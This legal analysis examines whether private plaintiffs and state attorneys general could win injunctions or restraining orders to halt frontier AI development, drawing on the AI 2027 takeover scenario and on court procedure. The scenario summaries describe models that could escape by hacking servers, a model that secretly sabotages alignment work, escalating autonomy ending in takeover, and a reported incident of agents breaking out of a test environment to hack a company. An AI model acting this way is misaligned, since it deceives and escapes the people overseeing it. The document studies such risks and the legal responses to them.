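# Courts, Injunctions and State Attorneys General in AI Takeover Scenarios

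## What do AI takeover scenarios say about courts and law enforcement?

An AI takeover scenario is a narrative or forecast, with dates, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Writers use these scenarios to make a general worry concrete. They give a company, a model and a month for each step so that readers can argue about whether the step is plausible. The heads of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) and national governments tend to make the decisions. Lawyers play little part, which seems odd at first, because people often sue large American companies and a judge can order a company to stop what it is doing.

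The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, from a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance. The story has one main branch point, a decision that leads to one of two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in charge, though at first only a small committee holds power. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as a forecast and say their goal is predictive accuracy.

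Two other prominent works have different aims. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a story about a company, Galvanic, and its model, Sable. The book's online *Resources for Part II* states that the story "isn't a prediction". In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a second scenario, which the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents as a recommendation. The decisive move in that scenario is an agreement between the American and Chinese governments to hold back superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, until 2040.

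*AI 2027* is worth reading closely for what it says about legal actors, because it dates events to the month and explains its reasoning in more than a hundred margin notes.

### What courts and state attorneys general can do

The United States has federal courts and a separate court system in each of the fifty states. Federal courts hear cases under federal law and some disputes between parties from different states. State courts hear most other cases, including most claims under state consumer-protection law. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a sufficient legal stake in the dispute. Someone injured by a product usually has standing, but someone who fears what a company may do next year may not. Rivals, customers and former partners can all be plaintiffs. For example, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026, according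 to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys one can be held in contempt, which can lead to fines or jail. Because a full trial can take years, judges can also issue interim orders. A preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, lasts until the court decides the case. A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a very short emergency injunction that a judge will sometimes grant before hearing the other side. To get either, a plaintiff generally has to show, among other things, a threat of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid later could not repair.

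A state attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies in the state's name. Voters elect most of them, and none takes orders from the President. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in the spring of 2026. The attorney general then sued the company in state court on June 1 over allegedly deceptive practices (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Like courts and Congress, attorneys general can also issue subpoenas, which are demands for documents or testimony backed by penalties.

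### Who decides in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the company OpenBrain plans to use each AI model to help build the next. In January 2027 its safety team finds that its current model, Agent-2, could probably survive on its own if it escaped, by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and evading detection. The company keeps the model in-house. AI 2027 lists the people who know its full capabilities as 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials: 15 from the White House, 5 from the US AI Safety Institute, and 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency. Chinese spies also know. The list includes nobody from the Justice Department, Congress, the courts or any state.

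The one direct discussion of courts comes a month later, when OpenBrain briefs the White House because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". In a margin note, AI 2027 explains why Congress or the courts could not: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." It gives no further argument and does not separate the faults of Congress from those of the courts. "Divided" fits Congress better, since courts do not need a majority of 535 legislators to act. The same note contains the text's only reference to American state governments. It lists "preempting state legislation", which means overriding state laws with federal ones, among the favors the White House could do for OpenBrain.

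By August the government is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees to catch a spy. Investigators would ordinarily need a judge's approval for that, but the scenario doesn't mention a judge or a warrant.

In September, researchers find that Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any human, does better on some alignment tasks (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) when they add random noise to it. They would expect this if the model had been secretly sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

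In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. The subpoenas are the most forceful legal act in the scenario, but they don't come up again, and no one testifies or challenges one in court. The White House meanwhile amends its existing contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The scenario branches at the committee's 6–4 vote.

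In the race ending, the majority keeps Agent-4 in use. The President later turns down a Chinese offer of a pause, and the committee gives the next model, Agent-5, more and more autonomy. The worried researchers, having lost the vote, "have no recourse but to cross their fingers". They might have some recourse under American law, since a person who can send a memo to a newspaper can also send it to a state attorney general. But by that point they hold security clearances, and the disclosure could itself be a crime.

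Law plays a larger part in the slowdown ending. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. According to an earlier note, the move would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if those companies' leaders resisted. But in the story they do not resist or file lawsuits. They accept token payments, and in return they get seats in the merged project.

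This is hard to reconcile with the February note. The courts are too slow and too deferential to stop OpenBrain, yet they threaten a presidential seizure enough that the plaintiffs have to be bought off. The two ideas can both hold because the trailing companies are rich, have lawyers on staff, would plainly have standing, and would not need a secret document to prove that the government had taken their data centers. Someone worried about Agent-4 has none of those advantages. On this reading, the scenario's case against the courts depends less on judges than on who could sue and what that person would know.

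Courts influence events at one other point, though only because the committee anticipates their reaction. In March 2028 it has to decide whether political candidates may use its most capable model, Safer-3, as a campaign adviser. It gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because of the unspoken threat that someone will blow the whistle. The members also expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if a committee picked the next president.

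The text also cites one real lawsuit. A footnote quotes an old email, made public through court documents in Musk's case, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk and Sam Altman about an "AGI dictatorship", meaning one-man rule through human-level AI. An appendix on how people might seize power through AI describes a chief executive who orders the company's models to make their successors secretly loyal to him. According to the appendix, this "would probably not even be illegal". If that is right, a prosecutor who learned of the order in time would have no crime to charge.

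The story does include some law, but nobody in either ending asks a judge to stop OpenBrain from training or using a model, and no judge issues an injunction or temporary restraining order against it. No prosecutor or state attorney general opens an investigation, even after the country's best-known newspaper prints the memo. Congress, foreign governments and the press all react to the leak within the month.

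### How much time the story leaves

The dates in *AI 2027* show roughly how long anyone outside the company has to act. The last interval in the table ends at the point of no return, after which no human decision could prevent the takeover. Kokotajlo and colleagues place it at the end of December 2027, "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of keeping control. Each interval is a range because they date events only to the month.

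| Interval | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| First strong evidence against Agent-4 inside OpenBrain → outsiders learn of it | September to October 2027: up to two months | The same |
| Outsiders learn of it → branch point (the 6–4 vote) | Within October 2027: 30 days at most | The same |
| Branch point → point of no return | October to the end of December 2027: two to three months | No takeover. The nearest equivalent is April 2028, five to seven months after the vote |
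| Whole span | Three to four months | Six to eight months |

In the April 2028 entry, OpenBrain lets its AI systems continue designing superintelligent successors, even though its alignment team knows that if the current model is secretly misaligned, nobody will find out until it is too late. The model turns out not to be misaligned.

The shortest interval matters most for a lawsuit. Someone outside OpenBrain who reads about the memo in the *Times* has at most 30 days before the committee votes, and perhaps only a few. For two or three months after the vote, an order to stop using Agent-4 could still, by the story's account, save everyone. As late as December, Agent-5 does not attempt an open coup because humans could probably still shut it down.

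AI 2027 calls its pace for 2027 roughly a median guess and says AI progress that year could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. Adjusting the whole span of the race ending by that factor gives anything from about 18 days to about 20 months. This estimate is crude because newspapers and committees do not speed up along with AI progress. Only an emergency order could matter in an 18-day crisis, while a good part of an ordinary lawsuit might fit into 20 months.

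A legal response might also never begin. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4 scheming. Even in their scenario, the leak depends partly on luck, because OpenBrain has spent the spring sidelining or firing staff with safety sympathies for fear that they would talk.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably call the timetable generous. In a note on the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they describe their own story as "especially slow and comprehensible" and add that Sable could plausibly have jumped straight to superintelligence. They also doubt that delay would help much. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they argue that if a company or government went longer before making a mistake, it would make no difference in the long run unless humanity stopped altogether. This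 is a serious objection to relying on judges, because a preliminary injunction provides that kind of delay.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, a halt of a few weeks changes the outcome, but only because people who know what to look for use the time well. After the 6–4 vote, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another, and have enough evidence to shut the model down before the end of October. *AI 2027* concedes that this branch rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

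In the team's 2026 scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not stepped in, at least two years later than in *AI 2027*. A later arrival gives courts more time beforehand, but it does not by itself lengthen the weeks between a leak and a decision. Openness from AI companies might lengthen them. Kokotajlo wants the companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outside groups can check their work, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Such a rule could shrink the first interval in the table to almost nothing. Judges cannot shorten that interval themselves, because they have to wait for someone to bring them a case.

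A lawsuit would not have to wait for the memo, either. In July 2027, five to six months before the point of no return, OpenBrain puts a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, on public sale. Outside evaluators had begun testing it a week earlier, and one found that with some extra training it was alarmingly good at guiding amateurs through the design of a biological weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway, at a time when 60% of Americans disapprove of the company. A plaintiff in July could sue over an ordinary legal wrong, such as a dangerous product or a misleading claim about safety, without having to prove that an AI system was plotting anything. The Florida suit of June 2026 is roughly of that kind.

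These scenarios raise two questions for private plaintiffs and state attorneys general. The first is whether they could obtain a binding order against a frontier developer in the three or four months after the first strong evidence appears, given that outsiders may miss half of that time. The second is whether, before there is any internal memo to leak, they could change what the company does by bringing ordinary cases about ordinary harms.

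## What must a plaintiff prove to make a court halt AI development?

A plaintiff suing to halt a training run must first show a stake in the dispute that the court recognizes, and then name a law that the company is breaking or is about to break. Many suits would fail at one of these steps. A plaintiff who gets past both can ask for a preliminary injunction, and the judge weighs the danger of the model against the harm a halt would cause only at that stage.

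### Standing and ripeness

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury, trace it to the defendant's conduct, and show that the requested order would probably remedy it. The injury must be concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the injury was not "certainly impending". Some later opinions accept a "substantial risk", but someone who fears that next year's model will escape its developer's control would struggle to meet either standard. The developer would also argue that a danger to all of humanity is not particular to anyone, although the Court has accepted that a concrete injury can be widely shared.

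Ripeness is a related rule about timing. Federal courts decline disputes that depend on future events that may never happen, and a dispute over a model that nobody has trained or tested yet is an obvious candidate for dismissal. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of how federal judges have dealt with AI in their opinions, finds that defendants often challenge standing or the court's jurisdiction. When they succeed, the judge never decides whether the algorithm did any harm.

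State courts can set their own rules on who may sue, and California's help nonprofits. The state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) let anyone sue on behalf of the public until 2004, when voters limited private suits to plaintiffs who had lost money or property because of the disputed practice. Justice Evans (2023), in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.*, held that a nonprofit can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter the practice. The California Medical Association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy against out-of-network referrals. Evans reasoned that those hours had economic value and that even a trifling loss is enough. But the organization must have had its mission before the dispute arose, and hours spent preparing the lawsuit do not count.

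Under this rule, a nonprofit that has already spent staff time responding to a developer's conduct can cite that time as a past loss, so it does not have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent just to get into court. A group formed recently in order to sue would have more trouble.

A year later, federal law moved the other way when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organization does not gain standing just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. This may explain why nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in state court in San Francisco.

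### Finding a law that fits

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous machines, points out that Congress has not given anyone a general power to stop an AI system, and that state AI statutes mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. Plaintiffs therefore have to fit their case into older laws.

Consumer-protection statutes are the easiest to apply. They forbid deceptive or unfair practices in trade, so a plaintiff can compare what a company told customers about safety with what it knew. Florida's Attorney General relies on such a statute in the state's suit against OpenAI. But winning this kind of claim leads most naturally to an order about marketing or sales, which a company could obey while continuing to train the product's successor.

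The UCL reaches further. As Evans explained, its ban on "unlawful" practices lets plaintiffs sue under the UCL over violations of other laws. Its ban on "unfair" practices can cover conduct that no other law forbids. A judge can also enjoin a company that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a plaintiff need not wait for the practice to begin. Private plaintiffs can get only injunctions and restitution (the return of money), not damages, but this limit matters little to someone who wants a halt.

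Public nuisance means an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as health or safety. The traditional remedy is abatement, an order to remove the cause, which makes nuisance one of the few legal theories aimed at a dangerous condition itself. Florida also pleads it against OpenAI. Courts disagree about how far it should extend beyond its original uses against blocked roads and foul water. California judges made paint companies pay to clean up lead paint, while Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to treat the marketing of opioids as a nuisance. A private plaintiff usually has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and judges want near certainty of harm before they stop a nuisance that hasn't started.

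Negligence covers the widest range of conduct. A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and an analysis in the legal magazine Lawfare applies this duty to developing and storing a model as well as releasing it. But a plaintiff must normally have already suffered an injury, and the usual remedy is money.

Charitable trust law bears most directly on how a company is structured. If donors gave money for a stated public purpose, a court can stop the recipient from using it for something else. In 2025 the judge in Elon Musk's case denied a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company because it was unclear whether a trust existed. *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* quotes her as writing that if one did, "the balance of equities would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". This theory works only against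 a developer with a charitable past, and it would stop a dangerous training run only if the run violated the charity's purpose.

*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a forum post by a non-lawyer, suggests a bolder theory: treating AI development as reckless endangerment, like building a bridge from poor materials. The post says the main obstacle is that under American law it is easy to stop people from repeating conduct that has killed before, but hard to stop conduct on speculation that it might kill for the first time. Reckless endangerment is also a crime, so prosecutors would decide whether to bring a case.

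### The four-factor test

The leading modern case on preliminary injunctions concerned whales. Environmental groups sued the US Navy over its use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, arguing that it should first have prepared a full environmental impact statement. A trial judge imposed six restrictions, and the Navy fought two of them up to the Supreme Court. Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, set out what a plaintiff must establish:

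1. The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning the legal claim itself.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of equities, a comparison of the hardships on each side, tips in the plaintiff's favor.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal claim need show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Roberts called that too lenient and required the harm to be likely. According to a treatise he quoted, the harm must also be likely to occur before the court can decide the case. A court asked to halt AI development would therefore consider the chance of disaster in the months or years before judgment, which is lower than the chance of disaster ever occurring.

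Even a developer's own warnings may fall short of this standard. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, putting the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Roberts put no number on "likely", but it would be hard to argue that a one-in-four chance with no date attached qualifies.

The rest of the opinion both hurts and helps such a plaintiff. The Navy won on the third and fourth factors because Roberts gave great weight to senior officers' predictions that the restrictions would undermine their training. The appeals court had dismissed those predictions as speculative, but Roberts answered that this is almost always true when a plaintiff asks a court to change what a defendant does. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the harm they feared was likely, while the Navy could rely on its officers' professional judgment about the harm to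 training. Courts give that deference to the military, and a private company could not claim it without the government's support.

Roberts also found it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, and that the case did not involve "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". A plaintiff suing a frontier developer could cite that remark. But Roberts also required the order to match the claim. The environmental groups were entitled at most to an impact statement, so he saw no reason to halt the sonar while the Navy wrote one. By the same logic, a plaintiff whose complaint is a misleading safety claim should not expect an order against training.

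Some judges prefer a sliding scale, on which a very strong showing on one factor makes up for a weaker one on another. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg defended this approach in her dissent in the Navy case. The federal appeals court for California and other western states kept a version of it, under which a plaintiff who raises "serious questions" about the merits can win if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor. But the plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely. The sliding scale can therefore help a plaintiff with a novel legal theory, but only if the harm is probable. Plaintiffs who fear an AI takeover tend to have novel theories, but the harm they fear tends to be improbable.

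California state courts are more flexible. They consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. They also deny injunctions to plaintiffs whose fears are speculative.

### A formula for the cost of mistakes

An older federal opinion treats the whole problem as one of expected cost. A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, and the distributor wanted an injunction to keep the contract alive until trial. Judge Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, started from the fact that a judge who acts in haste on incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong, and should choose the course that makes mistakes cheapest. The judge should grant the injunction only if

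P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Harms to third parties also count, on whichever side they fall.

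P is the probability that the plaintiff's legal claim is good, which is easy to confuse in an AI case with the probability that the model is dangerous. The probability of danger has to enter through Hp, the harm to the plaintiff. Posner did not explain how to value a harm that may never happen, but the natural extension is to multiply its size by its probability.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a plaintiff sues to pause a training run until trial.

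| Quantity | Symbol | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plaintiff wins at trial | P | 60% |
| Chance that the run causes a catastrophe before trial | | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of the catastrophe | | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm if the judge refuses (1/1,000 × $10 trillion) | Hp | $10 billion |
| Unrecoverable loss to the developer if the judge grants | Hd | $3 billion |

The left side is 0.6 × $10 billion, or $6 billion, and the right side is 0.4 × $3 billion, or $1.2 billion. The formula favors the injunction by a factor of five, and would favor it as long as the chance of catastrophe exceeded 1 in 5,000. The same plaintiff loses under the *Winter* test, which requires that harm before trial be likely. The claim will probably succeed, but the chance of a catastrophe before trial is only 1 in 1,000. Raising the stakes to $100 trillion would not help, because the requirement concerns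 only the probability of harm.

A federal judge has to follow the Supreme Court here, and Posner presented his formula as a summary of the usual factors, "not offered as a new legal standard". His colleague Luther Swygert dissented, objecting that the formula reduced a complex body of law to arithmetic.

There is also a sensible case for the stricter rule. Without it, the outcome depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the developer's expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, Hp would drop to $10 million and the injunction would fail by a wide margin. A plaintiff could also justify halting almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. The drawback of the stricter rule is that a judge who believed the one-in-1,000 estimate would have to let the run continue.

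A plaintiff can get around some of this by pleading smaller, more probable harms. The nonprofits' complaint opens with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, and then lists other intrusions by AI agents. Showing that more break-ins are likely would be much easier than showing that extinction is. But a judge who accepted that evidence would probably order better containment rather than a halt, since an injunction should go no further than the harm that justifies it.

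### Why a state may have an easier time

A state can enforce its own statutes in its own courts without showing a personal injury. Those statutes often expressly authorize injunctions. California's Unfair Competition Law does, and Florida's consumer-protection act lets the state sue to stop anyone who has violated it, is violating it or is likely to violate it.

In California, a statute that authorizes injunctions can change what the government has to prove. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county tried to stop a waste company from dumping materials that the county believed the company's permit did not allow. The California Supreme Court held that if a law specifically authorizes an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing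 that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then compare the actual harms. The court reasoned that the legislators who authorized injunctions had already decided that violations hurt the public, so the government need not prove this in each case.

This presumption lets an attorney general avoid the hardest part of the *Winter* test, because the state could begin with an ordinary violation and would not have to persuade a judge that disaster is likely. How much this helps depends on the order the state wants. The presumption might settle the matter if the state wanted a developer to correct its advertising, since the developer could hardly claim grave harm. But a developer ordered to stop training could easily show grave harm, and the judge would again have to weigh a certain loss against an uncertain danger. The state would still have to identify a law that training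 violates.

The Supreme Court has since refused a similar advantage to a federal agency. Starbucks fired several workers who were trying to unionize a store in Memphis, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, asked a court to order Starbucks to reinstate them while the board heard their case. The statute lets judges grant temporary relief they deem "just and proper", and the lower courts had required little more than reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks broke the law. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the four *Winter* factors apply unless Congress has clearly replaced them.

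That decision interprets a federal statute, so state courts can keep their own presumptions under state law. But it weakens any argument that governments deserve an easier test simply because they are governments, and it gives developers another reason to prefer federal court.

### The bond and the experts

A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction usually has to post a bond, money set aside to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. The distributor in Posner's case posted $5 million. The bond caps what the defendant can recover, and the defendant still has to prove its losses. In the invented example above, covering the developer's loss would take a $3 billion bond, which no nonprofit could raise. Judges often accept a token sum from public-interest groups, but they don't have to, and the larger the defendant's likely loss, the harder it is to justify a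 token bond. California exempts its state and local governments from posting a bond, which is another advantage for an attorney general.

A halt can cause real losses. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A federal judge had blocked the suspension within weeks because the department assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded, but the department soon issued a second order to the same effect. The judge's objection would also apply to AI, so a plaintiff who wants to stop several developers at once would probably have to show what is dangerous about each one's models.

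On the other side of the scale, Posner's opinion helps plaintiffs argue that their harm would be irreparable. The distributor's harm was irreparable mainly because the stapler company was insolvent and could never have paid a judgment. No AI company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions either. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's registration statement of November 2026, in which the company warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This inability to pay shows that the harm would be irreparable, but not that it is likely.

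A plaintiff needs experts to prove the risk, and experts disagree about it by orders of magnitude. Judges deciding on a preliminary injunction can consider evidence that they might exclude at trial, so a judge would probably at least read an alarming expert report, though it is unclear how much weight it would carry. In April 2026 the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI barred Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios before the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). That dispute was about OpenAI's commitments as a charity, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a judge would treat the same testimony in a suit about dangerous training.

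Statements by the developer's own staff are harder to dismiss. A memo like the one about Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would help a plaintiff more than any outside expert's testimony, because it would concern a specific model and come from people who had tested it.

### Should judges decide this at all?

A judge might find that a plaintiff has met every requirement and still think that the decision belongs to legislators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this argument about tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. It compares AI to technologies that whole industries build on, such as electricity, and argues that American law largely protects providers of those technologies from liability for misuse. It also argues that frontier developers would end up liable however careful they had been, and that statutes and regulation would work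 better.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that tort law already governs AI companies, since it applies to new technologies until someone passes a statute. He defends negligence as the main basis for liability because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. He would strengthen negligence law so that, if a model did something closely analogous to a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless.

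Others think the negligence standard requires victims to prove too much. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil objects that current law makes them prove carelessness and greatly limits punitive damages. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers liable for catastrophes even if they were careful (strict liability).

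This debate is mostly about who pays after an injury. Liability might make a company more careful, but it would not by itself stop a training run, and nobody could collect damages after a successful takeover. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability after the fact is inadequate and considers it partly counterproductive, because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Injunctions could have the same effect. If an internal safety memo is the best evidence for halting a project, a cautious company lawyer will advise against writing one. Ramakrishnan concludes that the country urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs.

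Plaintiffs can reply that California's legislature deliberately wrote the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) in broad terms and told judges to enforce it by injunction. This is a fair answer when they challenge a specific practice, such as testing hacking agents with weak containment. It is less convincing when they seek to halt a whole line of research, and California's appeal courts have said that trial judges may decline UCL claims that would require them to act as regulators.

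Perez describes how the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 within days of a second crash, without going to court and before anyone had established the cause. The agency let the planes fly again only after Boeing had corrected the fault. No agency has a comparable statutory power over frontier AI, so people who want a halt end up asking judges for one. Perez thinks courts and agencies are both least able to deal with a catastrophe that moves faster than they do, and Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that courts are already too slow for the pace of AI.

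## How quickly can a court issue an emergency order?

Within a day of hearing about a problem, an American judge can order someone to stop. An order that lasts for months usually takes weeks or months to get, and a higher court may suspend it soon afterwards. The objection that courts are too slow for AI, which appears in both *AI 2027* and Wilf-Townsend's article, therefore applies only to some orders.

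### From the complaint to a temporary restraining order

A plaintiff who needs an emergency order files a complaint, a motion for a temporary restraining order (TRO) and supporting sworn statements together. In federal court the clerk assigns a judge at random, usually the same day. In California's state courts each side can also reject one judge without proving bias, which can delay the case by a few days.

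Under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order (TRO) without hearing from the defendant only if the plaintiff swears to specific facts showing that irreparable harm will occur before the defendant can respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also describe any attempt to notify the defendant and explain why notice should not be required. The order expires after at most 14 days (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). The judge can extend it for the same period for good cause, so it lasts no more than 28 days without the defendant's consent. California state judges who grant a TRO without notice must hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 for good cause.

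The wait for a TRO depends heavily on how busy the court is. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, the median time from filing a case to a ruling on a TRO fell from 22 days in 2024 to four in 2025, according to figures from the analytics service Lex Machina reported by the news site Legal Newsline. Judges granted about 80 percent of requests in 2025, up from 42 percent the year before. *Room to Breathe* (2026), an account of the data by Lex Machina's parent company, LexisNexis, links the change to a shrinking backlog and suggests that judges may have granted more requests because they could rule while an order would still help.

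Lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, which technology companies often file, move at a similar speed. A Lex Machina report on more than 9,800 of them found that the median time to a granted TRO was six days, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Trade Secret Litigation Trends Reveal Important Timing and Budgetary Considerations* (2018).

### From a temporary order to a preliminary injunction

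A judge cannot grant a preliminary injunction until the defendant has had a chance to respond. Both sides file written arguments and evidence, and the judge may let them exchange some documents or question a few witnesses first. After a hearing, the judge has to explain the decision in enough detail for an appeals court to review it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions in the First Hundred Days of the Second Trump Administration* (2025) lists 25 cases from early 2025 in which federal judges blocked a Trump administration policy nationwide. In 13 of them, the judge granted a temporary restraining order (TRO) and later a preliminary injunction. By the dates in the list, the injunction came 13 to 28 days after the TRO, with a median of 21 days. The longest gap equals the 28 days that Rule 65 allows for a TRO, which suggests that the expiry date prompted judges to rule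 sooner.

These are favorable cases, because the plaintiffs won all of them and most were challenging written policies that both sides could read. A suit over an unreleased model would involve more factual disputes. In one of the 13 cases, the judge had already paused the policy six days before the TRO with an administrative stay, an order that gives a court time to think. Judges use such stays against government actions and other courts' orders, so a plaintiff suing a private developer could not rely on getting one.

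Most requests take longer. Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions*, which draws on more than 12,000 federal orders, puts the average time from motion to ruling at about two months. Judges rejected 63 percent of the requests outright. Contested trademark cases may be a better guide to a dispute between private parties about business conduct. LegalMetric, a litigation-data company, counted 152 such decisions in Arizona, which took 3.6 months on average. The ruling on Musk's request for an injunction against OpenAI took about as long, from November 2024 to March 2025.

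A few courts are much faster. In 2023 a judge in the federal court for eastern Virginia, which lawyers call the Rocket Docket, decided a motion against the Federal Highway Administration in a week. The judge gave the defendant six days to respond and ruled from the bench the next day, according to Troutman Pepper's *Temporary Restraining Orders and Preliminary Injunctions in the EDVA* (2023).

A full trial takes far too long to help in a crisis. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* for the year to September 2025 gives a median of 30.7 months from filing to the end of the case for the 1,462 federal civil cases that reached trial. The median was 17.8 months in the district that includes Philadelphia and 51.7 months in the one that includes Manhattan. Judges can shorten the wait by combining the trial with the preliminary injunction hearing, and courts can move much faster when the parties agree on the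 facts. When steel companies challenged President Truman's seizure of their mills in 1952, they got a preliminary injunction in three weeks and a final ruling from the Supreme Court in eight.

### Removal to federal court

A defendant sued in state court can often move the case to federal court by filing a notice, and the state judge must then stop work on it. This step, called removal, doesn't require a judge's permission, but the defendant needs a legal ground, most often that the complaint relies on federal law or that the two sides are citizens of different states.

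A company sued by a state government cannot use diversity of citizenship to move the case to federal court, because a state is not a citizen of any state. This makes a state-law case like Florida's against OpenAI harder to remove than a similar private suit. A company also cannot use diversity to remove a case filed in its home state's courts, which helps nonprofits that sue California companies in state court in San Francisco.

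If the defendant had no valid ground for moving the case to federal court, the federal judge sends it back to state court (remand). But the parties first have to file briefs on that question, and a judge who doubts the court's power over the case will be reluctant to issue emergency orders in the meantime. A defendant can therefore gain time even if the removal eventually fails.

Removal can also shorten an order the plaintiff has already won. In *Sample Farms, LLC, et al. v. ConocoPhillips Company* (2015), the plaintiffs had obtained a TRO in state court before the case moved to federal court. The day before the TRO was due to expire under Rule 65, they asked the federal judge to extend it. The judge refused because they had not shown good cause.

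### Stays and appeals

The losing side usually cannot appeal a TRO, because it expires so soon, but can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. In federal court the injunction stays in force during the appeal unless a judge suspends it, so the defendant has to request a stay, normally from the trial judge first and then from the appeals court.

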